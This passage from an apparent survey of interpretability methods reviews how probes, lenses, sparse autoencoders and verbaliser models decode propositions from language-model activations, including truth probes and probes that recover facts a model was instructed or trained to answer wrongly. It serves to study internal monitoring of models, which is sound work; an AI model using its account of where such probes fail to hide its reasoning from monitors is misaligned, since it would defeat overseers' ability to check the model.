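In *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani and Suresh searched for vectors that, when added to the activations of an unmodified GPT-2, make it write a chosen sentence. They succeeded almost perfectly with vectors of 768 numbers, and several different vectors could produce the same sentence. When they decoded points on the line between two of these vectors, points near the middle gave grammatical sentences, and the wording changed gradually, for example from "tale" to "story".

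Fluent output doesn't show that such a decoding is correct, because a decoder returns text for any vector. In Kerscher and Eger's second example, the sum should have turned "he is a doctor" into "she is a doctor". It did for two of the embedding models, but for a third the decoder returned "she is a nurse". Kerscher and Eger suspect a gender bias in that model's embeddings, though the decoder could also have picked up the bias from the news articles it was trained on. For an ordinary embedding, we could compare the output with the original sentence. The sum has no original sentence, so we would have to test the output another way, such as by checking whether we can use it to predict what the model does next.

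### How many words would a state need?

A state may contain too much detail for any short description. We can estimate how much detail a description captures by reconstructing the state from it and measuring the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 500-token text carries at most about 7,800 bits, or 15.6 per token. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the number of bits needed to store data to a given accuracy. The simplest case is an isotropic Gaussian vector, whose coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, each following a bell curve. With d coordinates, it needs

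bits = (d/2) · log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

One bit per coordinate leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, two bits leave a sixteenth, and so on. For 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives:

| FVE | Bits needed | Tokens at 15.6 bits each | Tokens at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,048 | 131 | 512 |
| 0.7 | 3,557 | 228 | 889 |
| 0.9 | 6,803 | 436 | 1,701 |
| 0.99 | 13,607 | 872 | 3,402 |

At the full 7,800 bits, the best possible FVE is about 0.93. Only a code that uses all strings of tokens equally often, including gibberish, could achieve this. Readable prose carries less information because readers can often guess the next word. If we suppose it carries 4 bits per token, the limit for 500 tokens falls to about 0.49. No verbaliser, however well trained, could do better on typical vectors of this kind.

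Real activations are easier to describe than an isotropic Gaussian with the same total variance, which is the hardest case, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the variance were spread evenly over just 100 of the 4,096 directions, an FVE of 0.99 would take only 332 bits, or 22 tokens at 15.6 bits each. The actual number of bits needed depends on how the variance is distributed, so we can't use the table to predict what FVE a verbaliser will reach on a real model.

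The limit also doesn't apply to states from short prompts. Our eleven-token sentence about spiders carries at most 194 bits, yet anyone with the model's weights can run the model on it and reproduce the activations with an FVE of 1.

FVE weights each direction by its variance, regardless of how much the model uses that direction. A description could therefore leave out most of the variance and still give the right proposition, or capture nearly all of it and miss a small component that distinguishes "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans".

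The same formula gives the minimum number of reachable states needed for some prompt to come close to an arbitrary vector. Matching typical isotropic vectors with an FVE of 0.7 requires at least 2^3,557 states, which is about the number of possible 228-token texts. Counting therefore doesn't rule out a close match among longer texts. But the model would have to spread its states almost perfectly evenly through the space, and nothing in its training encourages that.

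### Models that reason in vectors

In normal operation, some models enter states that no text produces. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. They produce this text one token at a time, and the vector for each chosen token becomes the next input. In 2024, Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method that skips the choice of token and uses the model's last-layer activation as the next input. Such a vector is often called a continuous or latent thought.

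*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compares Coconut with Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. Soft Thinking feeds back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the model gives "wug" a probability of 0.6 and "zug" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "wug" plus 0.4 times the vector for "zug". In general, no token has that vector, so no text leads to the states that follow.

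A model can't reach every sequence of states, even when its activations are fed back as inputs. The blocks move a vector by at most C, so each output lies within C of the previous one. Jiang and Haghtalab use this to prove that some pairs of successive outputs never occur, even if the initial inputs can be any vectors.

The best-known argument for continuous thoughts is that one vector can hold several alternatives at once, which researchers call superposition. ProsQA, a set of made-up logic puzzles, is a common test. In one puzzle, every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that writes out its chain of thought has to try "wug" or "zug" first, whereas a vector could represent both.

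*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a theoretical construction for such a search and finds the predicted pattern in trained models. After i steps, the continuous thought was much more similar to the vectors of items within i links of the start than to those of more distant items, and most similar to those of the items just reached. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) proposes how this can arise even when each training example shows only one path. The strength of the model's local search stays bounded during training, so the model need not commit fully to one path. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a method that shortens reasoning chains by a factor of 2.7 to 5.5, and interprets the vectors as several chains combined.

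Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found much less superposition in models that had first been trained on ordinary text. When they replaced a Soft Thinking mixture with the vector of its most likely token in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the activations before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. This is only limited evidence that the model discards superposition, because the mixtures contained little of it. Their average uncertainty was about that of a 96-to-4 split between two tokens, and in the more even mixtures the likely tokens were mostly alternative prepositions or punctuation marks.

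In their test of Coconut, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on ProsQA scored 99.0% with or without its continuous thoughts, and the final answer already dominated the readout at the first step. Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA did depend on their thoughts. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without, and its vectors gave weight to both the correct next step and other possible ones. Superposition therefore seems possible, but the best evidence for it comes from very small models trained for one task.

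Superposition alone wouldn't prevent us from describing a state in words. We can say that the route to the answer probably goes through "wug" but might go through "zug". Choosing among such sentences is harder, because a readout that lists "wug" and "zug" with weights fits more than one proposition. It could mean that Rex is both, which is true in the puzzle, or that one of them leads to the answer.

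### Decoding continuous thoughts

Continuous thoughts have no original text to check a translation against, so researchers usually compare them with the steps of a known solution. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) did this for Coconut and a similar method, CODI, on arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When they multiplied Coconut's thoughts by the unembedding matrix, the top-scoring tokens included the intermediate results 30, 40 and 70, in that order. Depending on the model, they found a complete known solution in up to 65–93% of the problems it answered correctly.

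Searching the ten top tokens of several vectors for a known solution could produce some matches by luck, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't need the solution. With it, they propose a step that a thought might encode, change the prompt and check whether the readout changes accordingly. For example, if a thought encodes 10 × 3 = 30, changing three crosswords to four in the prompt should change the 30 in the readout to 40. They could verify a full chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Many of the errors therefore remain unexplained, even though a translation would be most useful in those cases.

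A thought that can be read may also contribute little to the model's answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model with learned placeholder tokens in place of Coconut's continuous thoughts, so it never fed its activations back in. Correct intermediate results could be read from its placeholders more often than from CODI's thoughts, yet it solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. The control model also matched the search pattern that Hao and colleagues had taken as evidence of superposition in Coconut. Removing the thoughts was a better test of their role. It cut Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7% but barely changed it on the logic puzzles.

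Other researchers have trained decoders for continuous thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a linear map can reconstruct written reasoning steps from these thoughts with high fidelity. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a model that handles both images and text to take its own continuous thoughts as input and put them into words. The training rewards accurate wording and also shapes the thoughts themselves, so it can make them easier to translate.

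To a lesser degree, the same is true of Coconut and CODI, which both learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with vectors one stage at a time, so the vectors have to serve the same function as the sentences they replace. Successful decoding is therefore less surprising here than in a model that had never seen the steps in words. Researchers have also begun to train continuous thoughts with reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in that training keeps the thoughts close to sentences.

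## What can methods with a fixed list of labels recover?

Several decoding methods select their output from a fixed list. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no" or as long as the model's vocabulary, and in some methods a second network learns it. Most of these methods report a chosen property of a state, such as whether the text mentions an animal, but a few recover whole propositions.

### Linear probes

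A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. For an activation h, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h is the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all coordinates. Training sets the weights w and the offset b, using activations whose correct answers we already know. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability, and a score of zero gives 0.5.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and we want to detect texts that mention an animal. Two texts that mention one produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two that don't produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). A simple way to choose w is to subtract the second pair's average, (1, 1), from the first pair's, (4, 2), which gives w = (3, 1). The weighted sum is 9 halfway between the averages, so we set b = −9 to put the boundary there. A new text with activation (4, 0) scores 12 − 9 = 3, so the probe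 gives a probability of σ(3) ≈ 0.95 that it mentions an animal.

Most of what the state could contain has no effect on this probe's score. For example, adding (1, −3) to any activation changes the score by 3 − 3 = 0. In a model whose activations have 2,880 coordinates, 2,879 independent directions have no effect on a given probe's score, and the model could store anything along them. Finding it would take another probe, with its own labelled examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a great many probes between 2016 and 2019, for properties ranging from grammatical categories to sentence length.

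### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labelled examples, because its labels are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. It takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into token probabilities and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's last normalisation step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a ranking of next tokens, computed as if the model skipped its remaining layers.

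The logit lens only works if the earlier layer uses the same directions for words as the last layer. Suppose the last layer uses (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web", but a middle layer has these reversed. The logit lens would then show "web" whenever the middle layer represents "spider". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the known failures: the readouts are unreliable in early layers, they favour certain tokens, and the method doesn't work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

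A later method, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that makes the readout match the model's final prediction. But this training tends to make the readout skip intermediate steps. For our sentence about the animal that spins webs, it might show "8" at a layer where the model was still working with "spider".

The "spider" readout came from the Jacobian lens, which multiplies h by a matrix J before the final step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes J by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change at one layer affects the last layer's activations at the current and later positions. If J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The readouts are still mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic method has no label for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

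### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of labels, called features. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and the network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The list usually has many more directions than h has coordinates. Each fᵢ is zero or positive, and a feature is active when its fᵢ is above zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + … + fₙ, which pushes most of these numbers to zero.

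Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, so the coefficients sum to 7. It is also 5 times the third direction, which gives a sum of 5. The penalty is therefore smaller for the description with one active feature.

Nobody has to think of the features in advance, which is an advantage over probes. But training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model has to infer a label from the texts in which each feature is most active, and that label can be wrong.

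Barez and colleagues describe several common problems with the lists. Some features are never active, and others are duplicates. One concept may split into several narrower features, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature fails to activate when it should. The list can also change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, which makes it hard to regard any one list as the model's own vocabulary.

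### Why a list of features is not a proposition

As with "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", a list of active concepts could be identical for "The model plans to deceive the user" and "The user plans to deceive the model". To tell these two apart, a decoder has to recover who plans to deceive whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the Jacobian lens preserves information about which entity fills which role. The test used three models and 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted, who came first in the sentence and the grammatical construction.

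A linear probe on the full activation at the end of the sentence identified who had acted about 98% of the time. The researchers then kept only the part of the activation that they could express using up to 16 of the lens's token directions. Accuracy fell to 57–59%, where chance is 50%, and a random part of the same size gave slightly higher accuracy. More flexible probes didn't restore the lost accuracy. A probe on the discarded part was still 95–98% accurate.

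When the probe had to classify a pair of people missing from its training data, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell from 98% to 28%, far below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to the probing set-up. The state clearly contains information about who did what, but the probe hadn't learned a general way to read it.

In principle, an autoencoder could learn a feature for "the doctor as the one who acts". A separate feature for every proposition is much less plausible. With 1,000 people and 100 relations that can hold between two of them, there are about 100 million propositions, not counting those with negation or attitudes such as belief or desire. Sentences avoid this problem by combining a limited number of words, and a decoder of propositions needs a way to combine its labels too.

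### Decoding the state of a simulated world

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early attempt to decode whole propositions. It tested the language models BART and T5 on two worlds simple enough for a program to keep track of every fact. Alchemy has beakers of coloured liquid and instructions to pour, mix or drain them. TextWorld is a text adventure with rooms, doors and containers. Many facts follow from the text without being stated. For example, if a chest contains only a key, "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty.

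To test a proposition in TextWorld, such as "the chest is open", the researchers ran that sentence through the same model and averaged its activations to get a vector q. They averaged the activations at the story's mentions of the chest to get a second vector, e. The probe then scored the labels "true", "false" and "unknown" using products of the coordinates of q and e, so one probe could handle many propositions.

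The table shows how often the probe on T5 labelled every relevant proposition correctly. It also shows the best result for a network with random weights and the score for assuming that nothing had changed since the start.

| What had to be right | T5 | Random network | Assume no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts about one beaker | 75.5% | 64.9% | 62.7% |
| The whole Alchemy state | 14.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
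| All facts about one object or pair in TextWorld | 96.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| The whole TextWorld state | 53.8% | 11.3% | 9.7% |

Many facts are easy to guess, which inflates the 96.9%, so the whole-state scores are better evidence. They show that T5 tracks some changes, but also that T5 or the probe often gets something wrong.

Li and colleagues also edited T5's activations. They took one text that ends with the first beaker empty and another that ends with the second empty, and copied the second text's activations for the second beaker into the activations for the first text. Although no text had produced this combination of activations, T5's next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts.

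In Alchemy, the probe could read a beaker's contents mainly from the words that described that beaker. This makes it hard to translate a single activation into a description of the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found the same difficulty in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. In texts about objects in boxes, its probes did not recover the contents of all the boxes from the activation at the last token.

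### Matching names with attributes

We would like to decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from a model's activations on "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Ordinary probes can detect the two names and the two jobs, but we also need to match each name to its job. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, match them using a part of the activation that works like a tag shared by a name and its job.

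They treat the activation at a name or attribute as the sum of a word part and a binding part. Suppose the binding part has two coordinates, which are (1, 0) for both "Greg" and "nurse" and (0, 1) for both "Laura" and "physicist". The dot product is 1 for "Greg" and "nurse" but 0 for "Greg" and "physicist". The actual similarity between activations s and t is

d(s, t) = sᵀ U S² Uᵀ t

where U picks out the binding directions and S sets their weights. The decoder finds all the names and attributes in the passage, then assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

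To find the binding directions, the researchers estimated how the binding parts of two people differ. They moved both parts to their midpoint, so that the model could match names to attributes only by chance. They then measured which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to an attribute, restored the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 directions were enough. When they swapped the component along these directions between two names, the model answered as if the people had swapped countries, so it does use this component.

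In the main tests, each passage described the country, job and favourite food of two people, six propositions in all. The probes were trained only on simple templates. The table gives the share of passages for which each method recovered exactly those six, and includes asking the model directly as a comparison.

| Passage | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% |
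| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish, after training the model to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% |

A single mistake counts as failure here, so Feng and colleagues also divided the number of correct propositions by the number that appeared in either the true set or the decoded one. This gave 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish passages. Many of the errors come from recognising words rather than matching them. In the stories, the probes were right 99% of the time for names, 85% for foods, 92% for countries and 88% for jobs. If their errors were independent, all four would be right on about 68% of stories, and matching errors would account for the fairly small drop from 68% to 55%.

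In the last three rows, the probes recovered facts that the model's answers got wrong, though only partly in the Spanish case, where the overlap was 0.68. "Always answer the opposite" is a weak test of hidden knowledge, since a model that follows the instruction must represent the right answer or something close to it. In a separate test on gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so some of the bias seems to affect how the model matches people with attributes before it answers.

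These probes output propositions, but only from a small, fixed set. Each type of attribute has one relation, so the relation for a country is always LivesIn. If the probes detect both the name and the country in "Greg has never been to Peru", they can only return LivesIn(Greg, Peru). The similarity measure also had trouble distinguishing the second and third person in a passage about three people.

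### Information that the model doesn't use

A model may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. Earlier studies had decoded the state of the world from language models' activations. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) examined language models' predictions on simple procedural texts, which suggested that the models either hadn't captured that state or weren't using it.

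We can test for use by changing the property and watching the output. To remove what a linear probe reads, we subtract the activation's component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

In the animal example, this turns (4, 0) into (0.4, −1.2), whose weighted sum with w = (3, 1) is zero. If the output doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on that component, though it could have a second copy of the information in another direction.

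A change in output can also be misleading evidence of what a direction represents. Dawlah and colleagues found a direction in Gemma-3-12B that made the model more likely to name a chosen person as the one who acted when added, and less likely when subtracted. But adding it barely changed the gap between the model's answers for sentences where that person had acted and sentences where someone else had. A direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence changed the gap just as much. The direction seems to influence the answer without changing how the model represents who did what. This interpretation is tentative because a separate check on the editing method failed in all three models tested.

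The Jacobian lens directions sometimes mattered for roles. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B, removing the ten most active directions at the person's name cut the model's own accuracy on who had acted from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions barely reduced it. So a model can depend on the directions behind a list of concepts to identify who acted, even though the list leaves out the roles.

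### Probes that learn the task themselves

The worry that a powerful decoder does the reasoning itself applies even to linear probes. If activations have 2,880 coordinates, a linear probe can fit any assignment of "yes" and "no" to 2,881 of them, unless they all lie in one hyperplane. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on texts that weren't used to train the probe.

Testing a probe on new texts doesn't always rule out memorisation, because the same words occur in them. Hewitt and Liang addressed this in 2019 with control tasks. In one kind, we toss a coin for each word in the vocabulary and train the probe to predict the result, so that "webs" might always be 1 and "legs" always 0. These labels are random, so the model can't represent them as a meaningful property. Suppose a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the coin tosses. Its score on parts of speech then shows little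 more than an ability to memorise words. If it scores 97% and 60%, the 97% is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check by decoding facts about one object from the activations of another. In Alchemy, this did barely better than always guessing the most common contents. In TextWorld, it hardly mattered which object they used, and accuracy on T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The information may be spread over the whole passage, or the probe may have learned regularities in the game.

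### Probes for truth

A truth probe is meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Combined with a method that recovers the proposition, it would bring us closer to identifying the model's attitude toward that proposition. But the probe would have to work for every kind of statement, and early probes didn't.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. This could happen if a probe learned only to detect whether a city and country belong together. It would correctly classify training statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", but it would label the true statement "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

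The failure occurs only in some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. It measured the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In layers 4 to 10, probes that were almost perfect on affirmative statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, so they nearly always scored the false statement higher. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

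The training data and the model also matter. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites, and when used on larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that Levinstein and Herrmann's result depends more on the model tested than on the probes, which fits the better results in larger models.

Probes can also fail to generalise to new datasets. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions. The probes beat two simpler methods by nearly 20 percentage points on new questions from the same set, but failed to generalise to eight other datasets. They could also have been detecting how likely a text is, since true statements are often more likely than false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* tested this possibility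 by training probes to predict likelihood instead. These probes did well at identifying true statements where likelihood and truth were correlated, but worse than chance on some datasets where they were not. The models therefore represent something related to truth beyond plausibility, though this may not amount to believing a statement.

### How much can word associations explain?

Cities in the same region tend to appear in text with similar words, so a probe might predict a city's location from those associations without the model having anything like a map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this explanation by repeating four published decoding studies with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Barenholtz represented each name or passage by averaging the vectors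 of its words, without using a language model to process the text.

Two of the studies, by Gurnee and Tegmark, decoded the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures. A third found a "pain direction" in 25 models, using sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The fourth decoded characters' emotions from stories that didn't name those emotions. The original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used a set that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. In the table, R² is the fraction of variance in the coordinates and dates that the predictions explain (FVE).

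| Property | Measure | Static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.87 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.78 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Pain or a matched control | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Which of 12 emotions | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no figure on these stories |

The words that carry this information can be unrelated to geography. For example, the vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places were closer to the names of American universities. The ban on naming emotions also left associated vocabulary in the stories. Static vectors picked the right emotion for 41–51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. In a collection of Reddit comments, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

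Language models still did better than static vectors, but Barenholtz found that for places, most of their advantage came from identifying the right country. A predictor that receives only the country and always returns the average location of its places reaches an R² of 0.96–0.97, higher than Llama-2's. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude, which is weak but much better than the static vectors' 0.05–0.08. For historical figures, nearly all the variation in the year of death lies between centuries, and no method ordered people well within a century.

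Part of the advantage also came from identifying who or what a name refers to. Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two people with the same name, so Barenholtz tried static vectors with one for each Wikipedia article. These reached 0.79 on coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. On the year of death they reached 0.80, close to Llama-2's 0.82 on the same people. This comparison favors the static vectors, because each name had already been matched to the right article and the test items also came from Wikipedia.

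The language models still did better than the static vectors on some measures. Half of Llama-2's predictions fell within 758 km of the true place, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. The models in the pain study separated pain from intense positive experiences, which static vectors did only weakly (AUC 0.66–0.71). When Barenholtz left out a whole period of history during training, Llama-2 still had a small positive R² of 0.19 on that period, while the static vectors did worse than guessing the average. When a whole continent was left out, every method, including Llama-2, did worse than guessing the average. A real map should help most in such cases, so this result counts against the strongest reading of the original results, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, though larger models may do better.

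Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy can't settle whether language models have a model of the world without a comparison of this kind, but doesn't conclude that they lack one. Two of the original studies also included experiments that changed an activation and observed the effect, and the comparison doesn't apply to those.

Word associations can't explain how a probe matches names with attributes. "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." contain the same words, so their static word vectors have the same average, and no probe on that average could tell which person is the nurse. Feng and colleagues' probes could, and swapping the binding component changed the model's answers. This is stronger evidence that a model represents a proposition than high accuracy on latitude or emotion, though the probes covered only three relations.

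## Do models that answer questions about activations read them or guess?

A probe can only return answers chosen in advance. To get open-ended answers, researchers have tried giving an activation to a language model and asking what the activation contains. But the model may write a plausible answer without using the activation.

The method needs a target model, which produces the activation, and a verbaliser, which writes about it. They are often two copies of the same model.

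### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model turns every token of its prompt into a vector, so an activation can take a token's place. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the general recipe. Suppose the target model has read a sentence about France, and we want to know whether its activation at "France" contains the country's capital. We would:

1. Run the target model on the sentence and save the activation at "France" from one layer.
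2. Run the verbaliser on the prompt "The capital of X is", up to some layer.
3. Replace the vector at "X" with the saved activation.
4. Run the remaining layers and let the verbaliser continue the prompt.

This takes no training if the two models are copies of each other. If the verbaliser writes "Paris", the activation must have supplied something about France, because nothing else from the original sentence entered the verbaliser. But the activation may not have supplied the capital, since a verbaliser that recognises France can recall the capital itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers can add information of their own.

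The Patchscopes paper compared its method with linear probes on twelve kinds of fact, using GPT-J. Patchscopes named a food from a given country 63.8% of the time, against 5.1% for the probe, and a company's CEO 47.8% of the time, against 5.0%. The comparison overstates Patchscopes' advantage because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing a probe, and because Patchscopes could insert the activation at any layer and was counted correct if any of them gave the answer.

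Patchscopes can also show how an activation changes from layer to layer. When the target model read "Diana, Princess of Wales", the activation at the last word gave "Country in the United Kingdom" in the first two layers. By the fifth layer it gave a description of the title, and at the sixth a description of Diana. The prompt stayed the same, but the researchers inserted each activation at the layer it came from, so some of the differences could be due to the insertion layer.

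Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method around requests such as "Please repeat the previous message", where the activation replaces the message. They noticed that the verbaliser often wrote more than the activation called for. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the activation. They therefore score each word by how much the activation raises its probability, given the words before it:

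score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

The words "tourist attraction" are about as likely after "Mount Everest" with or without the activation, so they score low. But this scoring doesn't solve the problem with France, because "Paris" depends on the activation and so would score high even if the verbaliser supplied the link between the country and its capital.

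In the TextWorld adventure game, SelfIE correctly identified which of two possible states an object was in 60–80% of the time. A linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples is about as accurate.

### Training the verbaliser

An untrained verbaliser has never received another model's activations in its prompt, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained one on question-answer pairs in *LatentQA*. Barez and colleagues describe how another language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to take on a certain personality, along with a question and answer about it. The target model processes the control prompt, and the verbaliser learns to answer the question from the resulting activations. For example, the answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" is "Formal and professional".

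The answers in this dataset describe the prompt, and nobody checks whether the activations contain them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many of the answers are hard to retrieve from the activations. If the activations don't contain the information, the training rewards the verbaliser for guessing.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and a task in which the verbaliser predicts the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. This prediction task needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply examples. They call the resulting models activation oracles.

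An oracle adds the activation to the placeholder's vector instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder and v is the target's activation. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its length.

### Answering without the activations

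A verbaliser is only useful if it provides privileged information, which we can get from the target model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested whether earlier evaluations required privileged information.

They took six kinds of fact from those evaluations, such as the currency of a country, and used Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbaliser. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original input and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

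They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at all positions of one layer. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the question from the reconstruction alone. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Fact | Patchscopes | LatentQA-trained | Text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country's food | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
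| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The text-only model matched the trained verbaliser on average and clearly beat Patchscopes. With Ministral-8B in place of Llama, it averaged 0.68, against 0.61 for the trained verbaliser and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

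Patchscopes works from a single activation, which makes the input harder to reconstruct. It averaged 0.38, while answers based on reconstructed inputs averaged 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the reconstruction model. But Patchscopes again had one attempt per layer, and its average fell to about 0.10 when Li and colleagues inserted an activation at only one layer.

These results don't show that the verbalisers ignored the activations, because even a verbaliser that read them perfectly might do no better than the text-only model. The text-only model is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the same text. Bauer and colleagues make this point about a text-only model that they trained on the same tasks as an oracle. It performed about as well as the oracle, although they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. A test can distinguish reading from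 guessing only if the target and the text-only model contain different information.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews about these people. They then ran the target on text that mentioned one of them and asked the verbaliser about that person's attributes.

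In one version of the facts, the attributes fitted stereotypes about each name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table shows the average score over the six attributes.

| Facts | Model that learned them | Patchscopes | LatentQA-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the names | Target | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | Target | 0.12 | 0.04 |
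| Invented | Target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented | Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Invented | Verbaliser | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A model that had never learned about these people and saw only the text scored 0.15 on the first version, so names alone allow some correct guesses. When the attributes were shuffled so that they no longer fitted the names, the trained verbaliser almost always failed. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. For example, if a target had learned that somebody with a typically Japanese name came from Brazil, the verbaliser would tend to answer "Japan".

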